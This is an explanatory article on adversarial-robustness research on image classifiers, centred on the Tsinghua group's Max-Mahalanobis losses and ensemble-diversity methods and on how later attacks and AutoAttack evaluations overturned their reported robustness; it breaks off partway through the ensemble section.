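# Adversarial training research by Tsinghua-affiliated researchers: loss functions, training settings and diffusion-generated images

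## Background: adversarial training, how it is tested and who did this work

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models resist adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered by small amounts so that a model misclassifies them. The model is usually an image classifier. For example, an attacker can change the pixels of a cat photograph too slightly for a person to notice and cause the network to label it "truck". Adversarial training generates such altered images throughout training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. It is one of the few defences that kept most of their measured robustness as attacks improved. However, it requires a lot of computation, and the network loses some accuracy on ordinary images.

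Between 2018 and 2023, Tianyu Pang, Yinpeng Dong, Jun Zhu and colleagues at Tsinghua University in Beijing, later with Sea AI Lab in Singapore and Wuhan University, published papers on adversarial training and competing methods. Some proposed new loss functions or new ways of using a trained network. Others examined how training settings and noisy labels affect the result. The 2023 paper set leaderboard records using images from a diffusion model (which generates images by removing noise step by step). Judging these papers requires some notation and considerable skepticism about robustness numbers.

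### Images, attacks and losses

Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a dataset of colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is 32×32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. Researchers scale these numbers to lie between 0 and 1.

An attack adds a change δ to an image x, and the threat model is the set of changes the attacker may make. Under the ℓ∞ threat model, no single number in the image may change by more than ε. For CIFAR-10, ε is usually 8/255, so a pixel value of 100 on the 0-to-255 scale can end up anywhere from 92 to 108. The ℓ2 threat model instead limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, usually to 0.5. That is enough to change every value by about 2.3/255, or a single value by half its range. In both cases the attack is "white-box", meaning that the attacker knows the network completely,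 including its weights.

These budgets are conventions that researchers chose so that the true label should stay the same under any allowed change. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) treat robustness to such changes as necessary but not sufficient, since a model may withstand all of them and still fail on a rotated or recoloured picture.

For each image, the network outputs ten raw scores, the logits $z_1,\dots,z_{10}$. Softmax turns them into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. The cross-entropy loss is $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the true class, so it is near zero when $p_y$ is close to 1 and grows as $p_y$ falls. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_i p_i \log(p_i/q_i)$, measures how far the probabilities $q$ are from the probabilities $p$, and is zero only when they match.

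### Training against an attack

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the whole enterprise as one optimisation problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, $\mathcal{D}$ for the distribution of labelled images, S for the threat model and L for the loss. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the allowed change δ that gives the highest loss, and the trainer solves the outer minimum by finding weights that keep even this highest loss small. If the trainer could get it close to zero, the loss would be small for every permitted δ, so no allowed attack would work.

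Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so trainers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). Starting at a random point inside the allowed region, PGD repeats the step

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\, \nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)$$

The gradient gives the direction in which changing each pixel value raises the loss. The sign function discards the gradient's magnitude, so each value moves up or down by the step size α. The projection Π then moves any value more than ε from the original back to that limit. Training typically uses ten steps of size 2/255. The older fast gradient sign method takes a single step of size ε.

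The loss surface has many separate peaks, so PGD, which climbs uphill from its starting point, could miss a much higher one. Mądry and colleagues tested this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The peaks it reached were far apart, but their heights were almost the same, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that an attacker with access only to gradients would not do much better than PGD, and that a network trained to withstand PGD would also withstand other attacks that use only gradients.

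The standard form of adversarial training, PGD-AT, follows directly. At each training step it replaces every image $x_i$ with the PGD result $x_i'$ and fits the true label on that:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x_i'),\, y_i\big)$$

The loss does not include unmodified images. With ten attack steps per update, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, trained this way, had 46% robust accuracy under PGD, a record at the time.

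Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019) introduced TRADES, the main alternative, in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split the robust error, which is the share of images that the network gets wrong either unmodified or after some allowed change, into two parts. The natural error is the share it gets wrong unmodified, and the boundary error is the share it gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. Reducing one part can increase the other. Their toy example puts points on a line and flips the label from each interval of length ε to the next. A classifier that learns the pattern perfectly has no natural error, but an attacker can push every point across a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that gives the same answer everywhere has a natural error and a robust error of 50%, so its robust error is lower even though it is useless.

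So TRADES gives each part its own term. Zhang and colleagues derived it for two classes; in the multi-class form in common use it reads

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \beta \max_{x' \in x+S} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x')\big)\Big]$$

TRADES uses the true label only for the clean image. It trains the network to make the same prediction on the attacked image as on the clean one, even if that prediction is wrong, and it generates the attacked image by looking for the largest change in prediction, regardless of the label. PGD-AT fits the label on the attacked image and has no clean term. When the weight β is near zero, TRADES approaches ordinary training, and when β is very high, it approaches a classifier that always gives the same answer. The only comparable adjustment in PGD-AT is to change ε. Zhang and colleagues reported about 57% robust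 accuracy under white-box attack on CIFAR-10 and won the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge against some 2,000 submissions.

### Why weak attacks flatter a defence

True robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every allowed change. Computing it is intractable in general, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues point out, and NP-hard even for networks with one layer. In practice, researchers run an attack and measure the share of images that the network still classifies correctly. This share is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because the attack may miss adversarial examples that exist. A weak attack therefore makes a defence look more robust than it is, and researchers who propose a defence have little incentive to look for a stronger attack.

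The most common problem is gradient masking, in which a defence makes gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box security without a formal proof. They found that seven relied on this effect and built attacks to get around it. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) groups the mechanisms by cause. Some defences include an operation with no usable derivative, some randomise the network or the input so that the gradient changes at each query, and others feed a network's output back through further evaluations until the gradient explodes or vanishes.

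Masking can also arise with no exotic machinery, from the loss function itself. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, work through the case. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the image is

$$(p_y - 1)\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i \nabla_x z_i$$

When the network is almost certain of the right class, $p_y$ is close to 1 and every other $p_i$ is close to 0, so both terms are tiny, and computer arithmetic rounds them to exactly zero. PGD then has no gradient to follow. Multiplying all of a network's logits by a large constant produces this certainty without changing any of its decisions. Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence. An attack on its cross-entropy loss left 79.67% of the images correctly classified, while a full set of attacks left 40.22%. Dividing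 the logits by a constant was enough to make PGD effective again.

An adaptive attack is designed to defeat a particular defence, based on how that defence works. By 2020, researchers knew they should test their own defences this way. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences whose developers had tried adaptive attacks, and defeated them all. No single strategy would have worked against every defence. They concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each must be tuned to its target.

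### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, an automatic test they proposed as the minimum for any new defence. It combines four attacks with fixed settings, so the tester cannot tune them badly or in the defence's favour.

Two of the four are versions of PGD that choose their own step size. The step starts large, at 2ε, and at set checkpoints the algorithm halves it if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stalled, and then resumes from the best point so far. One version climbs the cross-entropy loss. The other climbs a loss that Croce and Hein designed to defeat the scaling trick, the difference of logits ratio:

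$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{z_{\text{rival}} - z_{\text{true}}}{z_{\text{first}} - z_{\text{third}}}$$

The numerator is the logit of the strongest wrong class minus that of the true class, so it is negative while the network classifies the image correctly. The denominator is the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying every logit by a thousand does not change the ratio. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant that tries to get the image misclassified as each of nine chosen classes in turn, which on CIFAR-10 are all the wrong classes.

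The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, rather than the highest loss within a fixed size limit. The fourth, Square Attack, doesn't use gradients, so masking them doesn't stop it. It tries up to 5,000 random changes per image and keeps those that help. A test image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

Croce and Hein ran the set of attacks on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. For all but one, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and the exception differed by 0.03 percentage points. The drop exceeded ten points for 13 models and thirty points for eight. One model, from Pang and colleagues, kept 89.48% robust accuracy under the cross-entropy attack but 0.00% under the targeted logit-ratio attack. The network of Mądry and colleagues fell only from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. Mądry and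 colleagues' conjecture about PGD looks reasonable for networks trained with PGD, but it was a very poor justification for testing every defence with PGD.

RobustBench is the public leaderboard based on this test. Its maintainers run AutoAttack on each submitted model themselves and rank the models by the result. A second column gives the lowest accuracy found with any attack, and a flag marks models for which AutoAttack may be unreliable and an adaptive attack is needed. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues exclude classifiers that have zero gradients, behave randomly or run an optimisation loop at test time, because these features tend to make standard attacks fail without making the model much more robust. The budgets are the ones above, 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, and 4/255 for ℓ∞ on ImageNet, a much bigger collection of larger photographs.

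The leaderboard also marks models that trained on extra data, since that gives a clear advantage. On the 2021 board, the top CIFAR-10 entry had 66.58% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and carried the mark. The third entry, at 64.64%, did not carry it, although it had trained on a million synthetic images. Generated images could therefore raise a model's rank among those listed as using no extra data, the category in which the 2023 paper from Sea AI Lab and Wuhan University later competed.

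RobustBench remains the most widely used benchmark of its kind, according to *VanillaBench* (2026). The RobustBench leaderboard shows how robust each model is, but it lacks ordinary, undefended models for comparison, so readers cannot see how much clean accuracy was lost to gain that robustness. *VanillaBench* supplies those models.

### Robust overfitting and the case for stopping early

A reliable attack shows how robust a network is, but not why. In early 2020, a study from Carnegie Mellon University cast doubt on the usual explanation, better algorithms. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) examined what happens when adversarial training runs to the end. In ordinary deep learning, test accuracy keeps rising slowly or levels off, so people train for as long as they can.

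They trained more than 75 models, on four datasets and under both threat models, and measured robust accuracy on the test set throughout. On CIFAR-10 they reran the recipe of Mądry and colleagues, which cuts the learning rate (the size of each weight update) after 100 and 150 passes through the data. Just after the first cut, robust accuracy under ten-step PGD jumped to 56.8%. Then it fell, and kept falling while the fit to the training images went on improving, down to 48.6%. This is robust overfitting. It turned up on every dataset they tried, as these results for the ℓ∞ threat model show:

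| Dataset | ε | Best robust accuracy under PGD | At the end of training | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |

Under the ℓ2 threat model the fall on CIFAR-10 was smaller, 2.7 points.

The remedy is early stopping, which means saving the network at intervals and keeping the best copy. Doing this for plain PGD-AT changed how the field's methods ranked. TRADES had reported 56.6% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD, and people had attributed its lead over PGD-AT to a better algorithm. With early stopping, PGD-AT on a WRN-28-10 (a wide residual network, 28 layers deep) reached 57.7% under the same attack. TRADES had also relied on early stopping for its reported figure. When Rice and colleagues trained it for longer,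 it peaked at 55.9% and ended at 49.4%. They also wrote that early stopping could match the gains of virtually all recent improvements on PGD-AT. They documented the comparison with TRADES most closely, and it mattered most because TRADES was the leading method.

Choosing the best copy by its score on the test set can inflate that score, so Rice and colleagues also tried choosing with 1,000 training images they had held back. On a smaller network this gave 53.1%, compared with 53.3% when they chose by test score, so the effect is not just a result of selecting on the test set. These results were measured only with PGD. Using AutoAttack, a stronger attack, Croce and Hein measured 53.42% for a released model of Rice and colleagues and 53.08% for the released TRADES model. The comparison is loose because the two networks were released separately, but the old gap did not reappear under the stronger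 attack.

Only more data clearly beat early stopping. Gentler learning-rate schedules smoothed the curve but lowered its peak. Larger networks performed better both at their best and at the end of training, but the gap between the two remained. Penalizing large weights, masking out patches of the images and blending pairs of images all did worse than early stopping when training ran to the end. Adding 500,000 extra images, labelled by an ordinary classifier, and stopping early raised robust accuracy under PGD to 59.8%, from about 53% on the same kind of network.

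The choice of when to stop training changed results on CIFAR-10 by about eight points, more than most new loss functions of the period did, and many papers did not control for it. The Tsinghua group later found that weight decay, another routine setting, can shift results by more than the differences between published methods.

### The researchers

Jun Zhu leads the Tsinghua group that produced the papers from 2018 to 2021. He earned both his degrees at Tsinghua, completing his doctorate in 2009, and then spent two years as a postdoctoral researcher at Carnegie Mellon, according to Tsinghua University's page *Jun Zhu*. A speaker biography from Tsinghua University (2026) lists him as Bosch AI Professor in the computer science department and associate dean of the university's AI college.

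Tianyu Pang co-wrote all the papers and is first author of most. He studied mathematics and physics at Tsinghua, finished his doctorate under Zhu in 2022 and moved to Sea AI Lab, the research arm of a Singapore internet company. The lab and Zhu's group collaborated on the 2022 paper, which examines whether robustness and accuracy conflict. The 2023 record paper lists only Wuhan University and Sea AI Lab as affiliations. Its link to Tsinghua is Pang, who shares first authorship with Zekai Wang.

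Pang has since moved on from this subject. According to KrASIA's *Tencent hires Pang Tianyu for Hunyuan*, he joined the Chinese internet company on 4 February 2026 as chief research scientist for its Hunyuan models, in charge of reinforcement learning for models that handle images as well as text. On 2 November 2026, the Chinese trade outlet DoNews reported in *消息称腾讯混元强化学习负责人庞天宇离职* that he had already left and would most likely start a company. Its only source was an unnamed insider.

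Yinpeng Dong, another of Zhu's doctoral students, also graduated in 2022 and stayed at Tsinghua. The university's page *Yinpeng DONG* lists him as an assistant professor in the College of AI since February 2025, whose work includes the safety and alignment of large models. Xiao Yang, who co-wrote four of the papers, completed his doctorate under Zhu in June 2023, according to his Tsinghua University page.

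The group published its 2018 and 2019 proposals before AutoAttack existed and before Rice and colleagues had shown the benefits of early stopping. Pang and his co-authors tested the proposals with the attacks available at the time.

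## Fixed class centres: the Max-Mahalanobis losses

In a deep image classifier, many layers turn the image into a feature vector, a list of numbers that describes it, and a last layer turns that vector into one logit per class. By 2018, researchers had put far more effort into the feature layers than into the last one. In *Max-Mahalanobis Linear Discriminant Analysis Networks*, Pang, Du and Zhu (2018) proposed redesigning the last layer by choosing one point in feature space for each class before training. They place these points as far apart as possible and train the network to map each image to the point for its class. A second paper, presented at ICLR 2020, kept the points and changed the loss. Both methods were meant to provide robustness without adversarial training and with almost no extra computation. In 2020, two other groups each reduced the second method's robust accuracy to almost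 zero.

### Placing the centres

The 2018 argument starts from an idealised case in which the feature vectors of each class form a round Gaussian cloud around a centre, all clouds have the same spread, and the classifier picks the class with the nearest centre. An attacker has to push a point across the boundary halfway between its own centre and another. Pang and colleagues proved that the expected distance to this boundary grows with the distance between the two centres, and is almost exactly half of it once the centres are well separated. They therefore scored a classifier's robustness as half the smallest distance between any two centres. The method is called Max-Mahalanobis because it makes this smallest distance as large as possible, using the Mahalanobis distance, which is measured in units of a cloud's spread.

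Moving all the centres outwards would raise this score without limit, so the method gives them all the same length and only the angles remain to be chosen. Let $u_1,\dots,u_L$ be the centres of L classes, scaled to length 1. The squared length of their sum cannot be negative:

$$0 \le \Big\|\sum_i u_i\Big\|^2 = L + \sum_{i\neq j}\cos(u_i,u_j)$$

The last sum has L(L−1) terms, so the average cosine is at least −1/(L−1). The closest pair has the largest cosine, which cannot be below the average. The best arrangement therefore gives every pair a cosine of exactly −1/(L−1).

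A short algorithm builds the centres one coordinate at a time. It puts the first centre on the first axis. It then gives each later centre whatever coordinates produce the right cosine with all the earlier ones, and puts the leftover length on a new axis. With three classes this gives

$$(1,\,0),\quad \left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\quad \left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

These are the corners of an equilateral triangle, 120° apart as seen from its middle, and each pair has a cosine of −1/2. Ten classes need at least nine dimensions. The first three centres are (1, 0, 0, …), (−0.111, 0.994, 0, …) and (−0.111, −0.124, 0.986, …), and every pair among the ten has a cosine of −1/9, an angle of about 96°. Both papers multiply the centres by 10, so any two lie 14.9 apart and the boundary between them is about 7.5 from each.

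The gain from optimal placement shrinks as classes are added. With CIFAR-100's 100 classes, the best possible angle between centres is 90.6°, barely more than perpendicular.

### The 2018 loss and its results

In the first paper the network still trains with cross-entropy. The probability of a class depends on how close the feature vector z is to that class's centre μ, and because all centres have the same length, the loss simplifies to

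$$-\log \frac{e^{z^\top \mu_y}}{\sum_l e^{z^\top \mu_l}}$$

This is an ordinary softmax classifier whose last layer has been frozen at the chosen centres. Only the feature layers learn.

On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-32 (a residual network with 32 layers) trained this way misclassified 8.04% of clean images, compared with 7.13% for the ordinary version. Pang and colleagues tested robustness with the basic iterative method, which is PGD without the random start. With changes of up to 0.04 per pixel value (about 10/255), the ordinary network classified 5.5% of the images correctly and the new one 91.2%. With changes of up to 0.20 (51/255), the new network still classified 89.7% correctly.

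The network lost only 1.5 points when the budget was made five times larger, which should have been a warning, since the 2018 paper puts the threshold at which people notice the noise at about 0.05. When another defence kept high accuracy under enormous changes, Tramèr and colleagues later treated this as a telltale sign of gradient masking. The 2018 paper's results with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that works, were also evidence against its headline result. The attack fooled both networks on nearly every image. It needed larger changes for the new network, an average distortion of 2.80 on the 0-to-255 scale against 0.67, but 2.80 is still small.

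The comparison with adversarial training was weak too. The authors made adversarial examples against a trained network and then fine-tuned it on an equal mix of these and clean images, instead of using PGD-AT.

### Squared distance instead of softmax

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, blamed the softmax. A softmax loss depends only on the differences between logits, so a network can lower it by pushing features ever further in a favourable direction. Nothing tells the features of one class to stay together. Their replacement, the Max-Mahalanobis center (MMC) loss, keeps the 2018 centres and drops the softmax from training:

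$$L_{\mathrm{MMC}}(z, y) = \tfrac12 \,\|z - \mu_y\|^2$$

At test time the network predicts the class with the nearest centre. An earlier "center loss" from face recognition also pulled features towards class centres, but it learned the centres during training. It needs a softmax loss beside it, because on its own it lets features and centres all shrink to zero, which can't happen when the centres are fixed.

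The case for robustness rests on sample density, the number of training points per unit of volume around a feature vector. Theoretical work had suggested that robust classifiers need many more training examples than ordinary ones. Pang and colleagues reasoned that if nobody can add images, a loss can at least pack the existing ones closely together in feature space, so that each has enough neighbours for robust learning. Under the new loss, all points of a class with loss C lie on a sphere of radius $\sqrt{2C}$ around the centre. In d dimensions the density there is

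$$\mathrm{density} \propto \frac{N_k\, p_k(C)}{C^{(d-1)/2}}$$

where $N_k$ is the number of training images in class k and $p_k(C)$ is the share of them near that loss. As training drives C towards zero, the sphere shrinks and the density climbs steeply. Under the softmax losses they analysed, the density depends instead on the number of images that share both a true class and a strongest rival class. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, that is 500 on average rather than 5,000.

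The theorem is correct but does not establish robustness, because it describes where the training images land in feature space, whereas an attacker changes pixels. The loss does not limit how far a small change in the image can move the features. If a pixel change of 8/255 can move the feature vector 7.5 units towards another centre, a tight cluster at the starting point gives no protection. The cluster is dense because other photographs map to nearby points, and training the network to map 5,000 cat pictures to one point does not ensure that it maps a slightly altered cat picture there too. The 2018 paper has the same gap. It proves that the centres are optimal for clouds in feature space, but assumes without proof that the benefit carries over to images.

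### What the group's own tests showed

Pang and colleagues knew that a new loss could mislead an attack built for the old one, and they adapted their attacks. Their untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong answer, pushed the features away from the true centre. Their targeted attack pulled the features towards the centre of one chosen wrong class. These are the results for a ResNet-32 at ε = 8/255, with adapted attacks on the networks that use the centre loss:

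| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Targeted PGD-50 | Untargeted PGD-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | 92.9% | ≤1% | 3.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2018 loss | 92.4% | ≤1% | 9.7% |
| CIFAR-10, centre loss with random centres | 92.3% | 20.9% | 18.4% |
| CIFAR-10, centre loss | 92.7% | 26.6% | 24.8% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training with cross-entropy | 80.9% | 69.4% | 53.9% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training with centre loss | 81.8% | 70.1% | 55.0% |
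| CIFAR-100, cross-entropy | 72.3% | ≤1% | 7.4% |
| CIFAR-100, centre loss | 71.9% | 15.1% | 21.9% |

In the second row, the 2018 loss kept at most 1% accuracy, even though the perturbation budget was smaller than the 0.04 at which it had earlier kept 91.2%. The group's own tests thus overturned its first proposal before any outsider's did.

In the third row, the centres were placed at random on the sphere instead of at the optimal angles. This still gave most of the measured gain, so the squared-distance loss mattered more than the angles. A deeper network, ResNet-110, raised accuracy under untargeted PGD-50 on CIFAR-10 to 31.4%. The paper has no adversarial training results for CIFAR-100, but the group's code page, *Max-Mahalanobis Training*, offers an adversarially trained CIFAR-100 model for download.

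In the two rows with adversarial training, the training examples came from untargeted PGD, and the centre loss added 1.1 points. With training examples from targeted PGD, it added 5.7 points, raising accuracy under untargeted PGD-50 from 47.8% to 53.5%. Doubling the attack budget to 16/255 widened the gap in that setting to 29.1 points, with 45.1% for the centre loss and 16.0% without it. The centre-loss network lost only 8.4 points from the doubling, which looks a lot like the 2018 pattern.

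To rule out gradient masking, Pang and colleagues ran SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs instead of computing them directly. As they raised the number of samples per estimate from 128 to 8,192, accuracy under the untargeted version fell from 57% to 37%, close to the 36.0% under ten-step PGD. They took this agreement as a sign of real robustness. However, both attacks pursued the same objective, so the agreement shows only that the gradients of that objective were accurate, not that the objective was a good one.

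Maximising the distance from the true centre was a poor objective for the attack, because it can raise the loss without changing the prediction. Suppose an image's features sit exactly on the true centre and the attack pushes them straight outwards to twice their original length. The loss rises from 0 to 50, but the features are now 10 units from the true centre and 23.3 units from every other centre, so the prediction stays the same. Moving them halfway towards a wrong centre would have raised the loss to only 28, yet brought them to the decision boundary. The paper's appendix recommends a better objective for causing misclassification, the distance to the nearest wrong centre minus the distance to the true one, but the paper uses it only in the Carlini–Wagner attack.

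### Thirteen published defences

Tramèr and colleagues examined whether the adaptive attacks that researchers ran on their own defences were adequate. They chose thirteen defences accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, so independent reviewers had already judged each one sound. Each had to illustrate a clear idea, and they took only one defence per idea. They reported on every defence they had initially selected. Three came from the Tsinghua group: the centre loss, an ensemble trained to make diverse predictions, and a method that mixes the input with other images at test time. They picked the centre loss to represent the many defences that replace cross-entropy, and expected it to be a strong candidate because it strengthened an earlier defence.

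For each defence, they read the paper and the code, wrote down why the original tests might have missed adversarial examples, and tested those guesses until an attack worked. They also published the failed attempts. Earlier papers had usually shown only the final attack, so readers learned little about how to find one.

The attacks defeated some defences without cutting their accuracy to zero. One classifier that combined detectors for each class dropped from 55% to 37% accuracy. Most of the others were no more robust than an undefended network. Twelve of the thirteen author teams replied and confirmed that the attacks worked.

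The attacks were simpler than the ones they replaced. The developers of one detection method had combined four loss terms into a single objective that was unlikely to optimise all four at once. Tramèr and colleagues preferred plain gradient steps on a loss whose increase reliably brings the attack closer to success. They often found it easier to target each wrong class in turn than to write one good loss for "any wrong class". They tried gradient-free attacks when gradients looked unreliable, and they attacked the complete system unless one component clearly mattered most.

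They also found that combining a new method with adversarial training can be far worse than adversarial training alone. One defence used an activation function designed to destroy gradients, and its developers claimed 50.0% robust accuracy when they added adversarial training. An attack that averaged gradients over 20,000 random points near each image reduced this to 0.16%. Adversarial training needs an attack that finds real adversarial examples during training, and the activation function had disabled that attack.

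They also warned against copying their attacks, because for any fixed attack, someone can build a defence that stops it but is still not robust. Testing a defence against existing attacks is therefore only a sanity check.

### How the centre loss failed

Tramèr and colleagues first examined the network's logits, which are the negative squared distances from the features to the class centres. The largest logit tended to be near 0 and the others near −200. This is expected because when the features lie on the true class's centre, the squared distance to each of the other nine centres is 222.

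With a logit gap of 200, softmax gives the lower-scoring class a probability of about $e^{-200}$, or $10^{-87}$, which rounds to zero in the single-precision arithmetic that networks normally use. This is an extreme case of the vanishing gradient that Croce and Hein describe, where PGD on the cross-entropy loss leaves the image where it started and the image counts as robust. The 2018 loss probably had the same problem, since features on the true centre produce a gap of 111, and $e^{-111}$ also rounds to zero.

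Dividing the logits by a large constant, the usual remedy, lowered accuracy only from 24% to 18% here. That was not enough to break the defence, but they still found the drop worrying.

So they left out the softmax and attacked the rule the network actually uses, which is to pick the nearest centre. For each wrong class t they minimised

$$\|g(x') - \mu_t\|^2$$

where g(x′) is the feature vector of the altered image, and counted the attack as successful if any of the wrong classes worked. This objective gives a strong gradient exactly where cross-entropy gives none, because at the start the features are still about 15 units from the target. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell below 0.5% at ε = 0.031, which is 8/255 to within rounding.

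Tramèr and colleagues' further claim that the original paper contained no analysis of adaptive attacks is wrong, or at least too strong. The targeted attack of Pang and colleagues uses practically the same formula as theirs, and it left 26.6% of the images correctly classified. The main difference in the published descriptions is that Pang's group aimed at one target label, while the later attack tried every wrong class. The released code may have added to the confusion because, according to *Max-Mahalanobis Training*, anyone who wants the adaptive attack has to replace the cross-entropy loss in the attack library by hand.

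AutoAttack also broke this defence, without any tuning. It cut the accuracy of Pang and colleagues' ResNet-110 model to 0.00%, and even the untargeted logit-ratio attack cut it to 0.49%. A good standard test would have been enough for this defence, whether or not other defences need attacks designed by hand.

### The centre loss inside adversarial training

These results refute the centre loss as a defence by itself. They don't settle whether it helps adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues report no attack on the combined version, and they explicitly decline to say that the techniques they examined have no merit. Croce and Hein did test an adversarially trained ResNet-32 with the centre loss. Here it is beside the network of Mądry and colleagues, a larger WRN-34-10, both on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255:

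| Test | Adversarial training with centre loss | Mądry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 80.89% | 87.14% |
| Robust accuracy in the original paper | 55.0% | 47.04% |
| Cross-entropy attack | 57.07% | 44.75% |
| Targeted logit-ratio attack | 43.50% | 44.28% |
| Square Attack (no gradients) | 49.73% | 53.10% |
| AutoAttack (all four attacks) | 43.48% | 44.04% |

For Mądry's network, the cross-entropy attack is nearly as strong as the full set of attacks, within a point, and Square Attack is much weaker. This is expected, since an attacker with gradients has more information. With the centre loss, however, Square Attack, which uses random search instead of gradients, beats the cross-entropy attack by more than seven points. Adversarial training had given the network real robustness, but the centre loss was still masking gradients and inflating the measured robustness.

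A result of 43.48% is respectable for a small network, but Croce and Hein tested no matching ResNet-32 trained with cross-entropy, so the result does not show that the centre loss helped. In the closest published comparison, the centre loss gained 1.1 points, but its published accuracy was 11.5 points too high. For Mądry's network, TRADES and the early-stopped model of Rice and colleagues, AutoAttack lowered the reported accuracy by only 3.0 to 4.6 points. If the cross-entropy ResNet-32 had lost about as much from its published 53.9%, it would have ended near 50%, well above the centre loss's 43.48%. This estimate is rough because it draws on different networks and attacks, but it gives no reason to expect a benefit from the centre loss.

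The group continued to work on feature geometry, next by normalising features inside adversarial training. It did not publicly abandon the centre loss. In *Adversarially Robust Machine Learning*, a talk from about 2021, Pang still labelled the loss's results as robustness to adaptive attacks and left out the 2020 findings. The same slides list adversarial training and formally certified defences as the approaches on which defence research had converged.

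## Training an ensemble to disagree

Between its two papers on fixed class centres, the Tsinghua group tried to make ensembles robust. An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, called its members, and usually classifies more accurately than any of them alone. An attacker has to fool enough members to change the average, but this is made easier because adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an image altered to fool one network also fools others trained on the same data. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) proposed training the members together so that they agree on the right class and differ on the wrong ones. They reported 48.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a small attack, which Tramèr and colleagues reduced to zero a year later.

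### Diversity among the wrong answers

Networks trained separately on the same photographs tend to share weaknesses. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), who introduced the later ensemble method *DVERGE*, attribute this to "non-robust features", patterns that predict the label well but that tiny pixel changes can disturb. Separately trained networks learn similar features of this kind, so the same change can fool all of them.

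Earlier research on ensembles had mostly defined diversity by the members' errors. That suits weak classifiers, but accurate networks can only make more varied errors by making more errors. Pang and colleagues therefore left the true class out of the definition. For each member they took the predicted probabilities, deleted the entry for the true class y and scaled the remaining list to length 1. With these lists as the columns of a matrix $\tilde M_{\setminus y}$, the ensemble diversity is

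$$\mathrm{ED} = \det\big(\tilde M_{\setminus y}^{\top}\tilde M_{\setminus y}\big)$$

This is the squared volume of the box whose edges are the columns. It is 0 if two members distribute their wrong-class probability in the same proportions, and 1 if all the columns are perpendicular.

Suppose there are four classes, the image shows a cat, and three members each give "cat" a probability of 0.7. They can divide the other 0.3 among dog, truck and ship in different ways:

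| Member 1 (dog, truck, ship) | Member 2 | Member 3 | ED |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.20, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.20, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.20 | 0.5 |
| 0.30, 0, 0 | 0, 0.30, 0 | 0, 0, 0.30 | 1 |

In every row, the ensemble's average is 0.7 for cat and 0.1 for each other class. The volume goes from its minimum to its maximum, while the ensemble's prediction and each member's top choice stay the same.

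The adaptive diversity promoting (ADP) regulariser adds a second term, the entropy $\mathcal H$ of the averaged prediction $\bar F$, which is higher when the probability is more spread out. Training minimises

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathrm{CE}(F^k, y) \;-\; \alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\bar F)\;-\;\beta \log \mathrm{ED}$$

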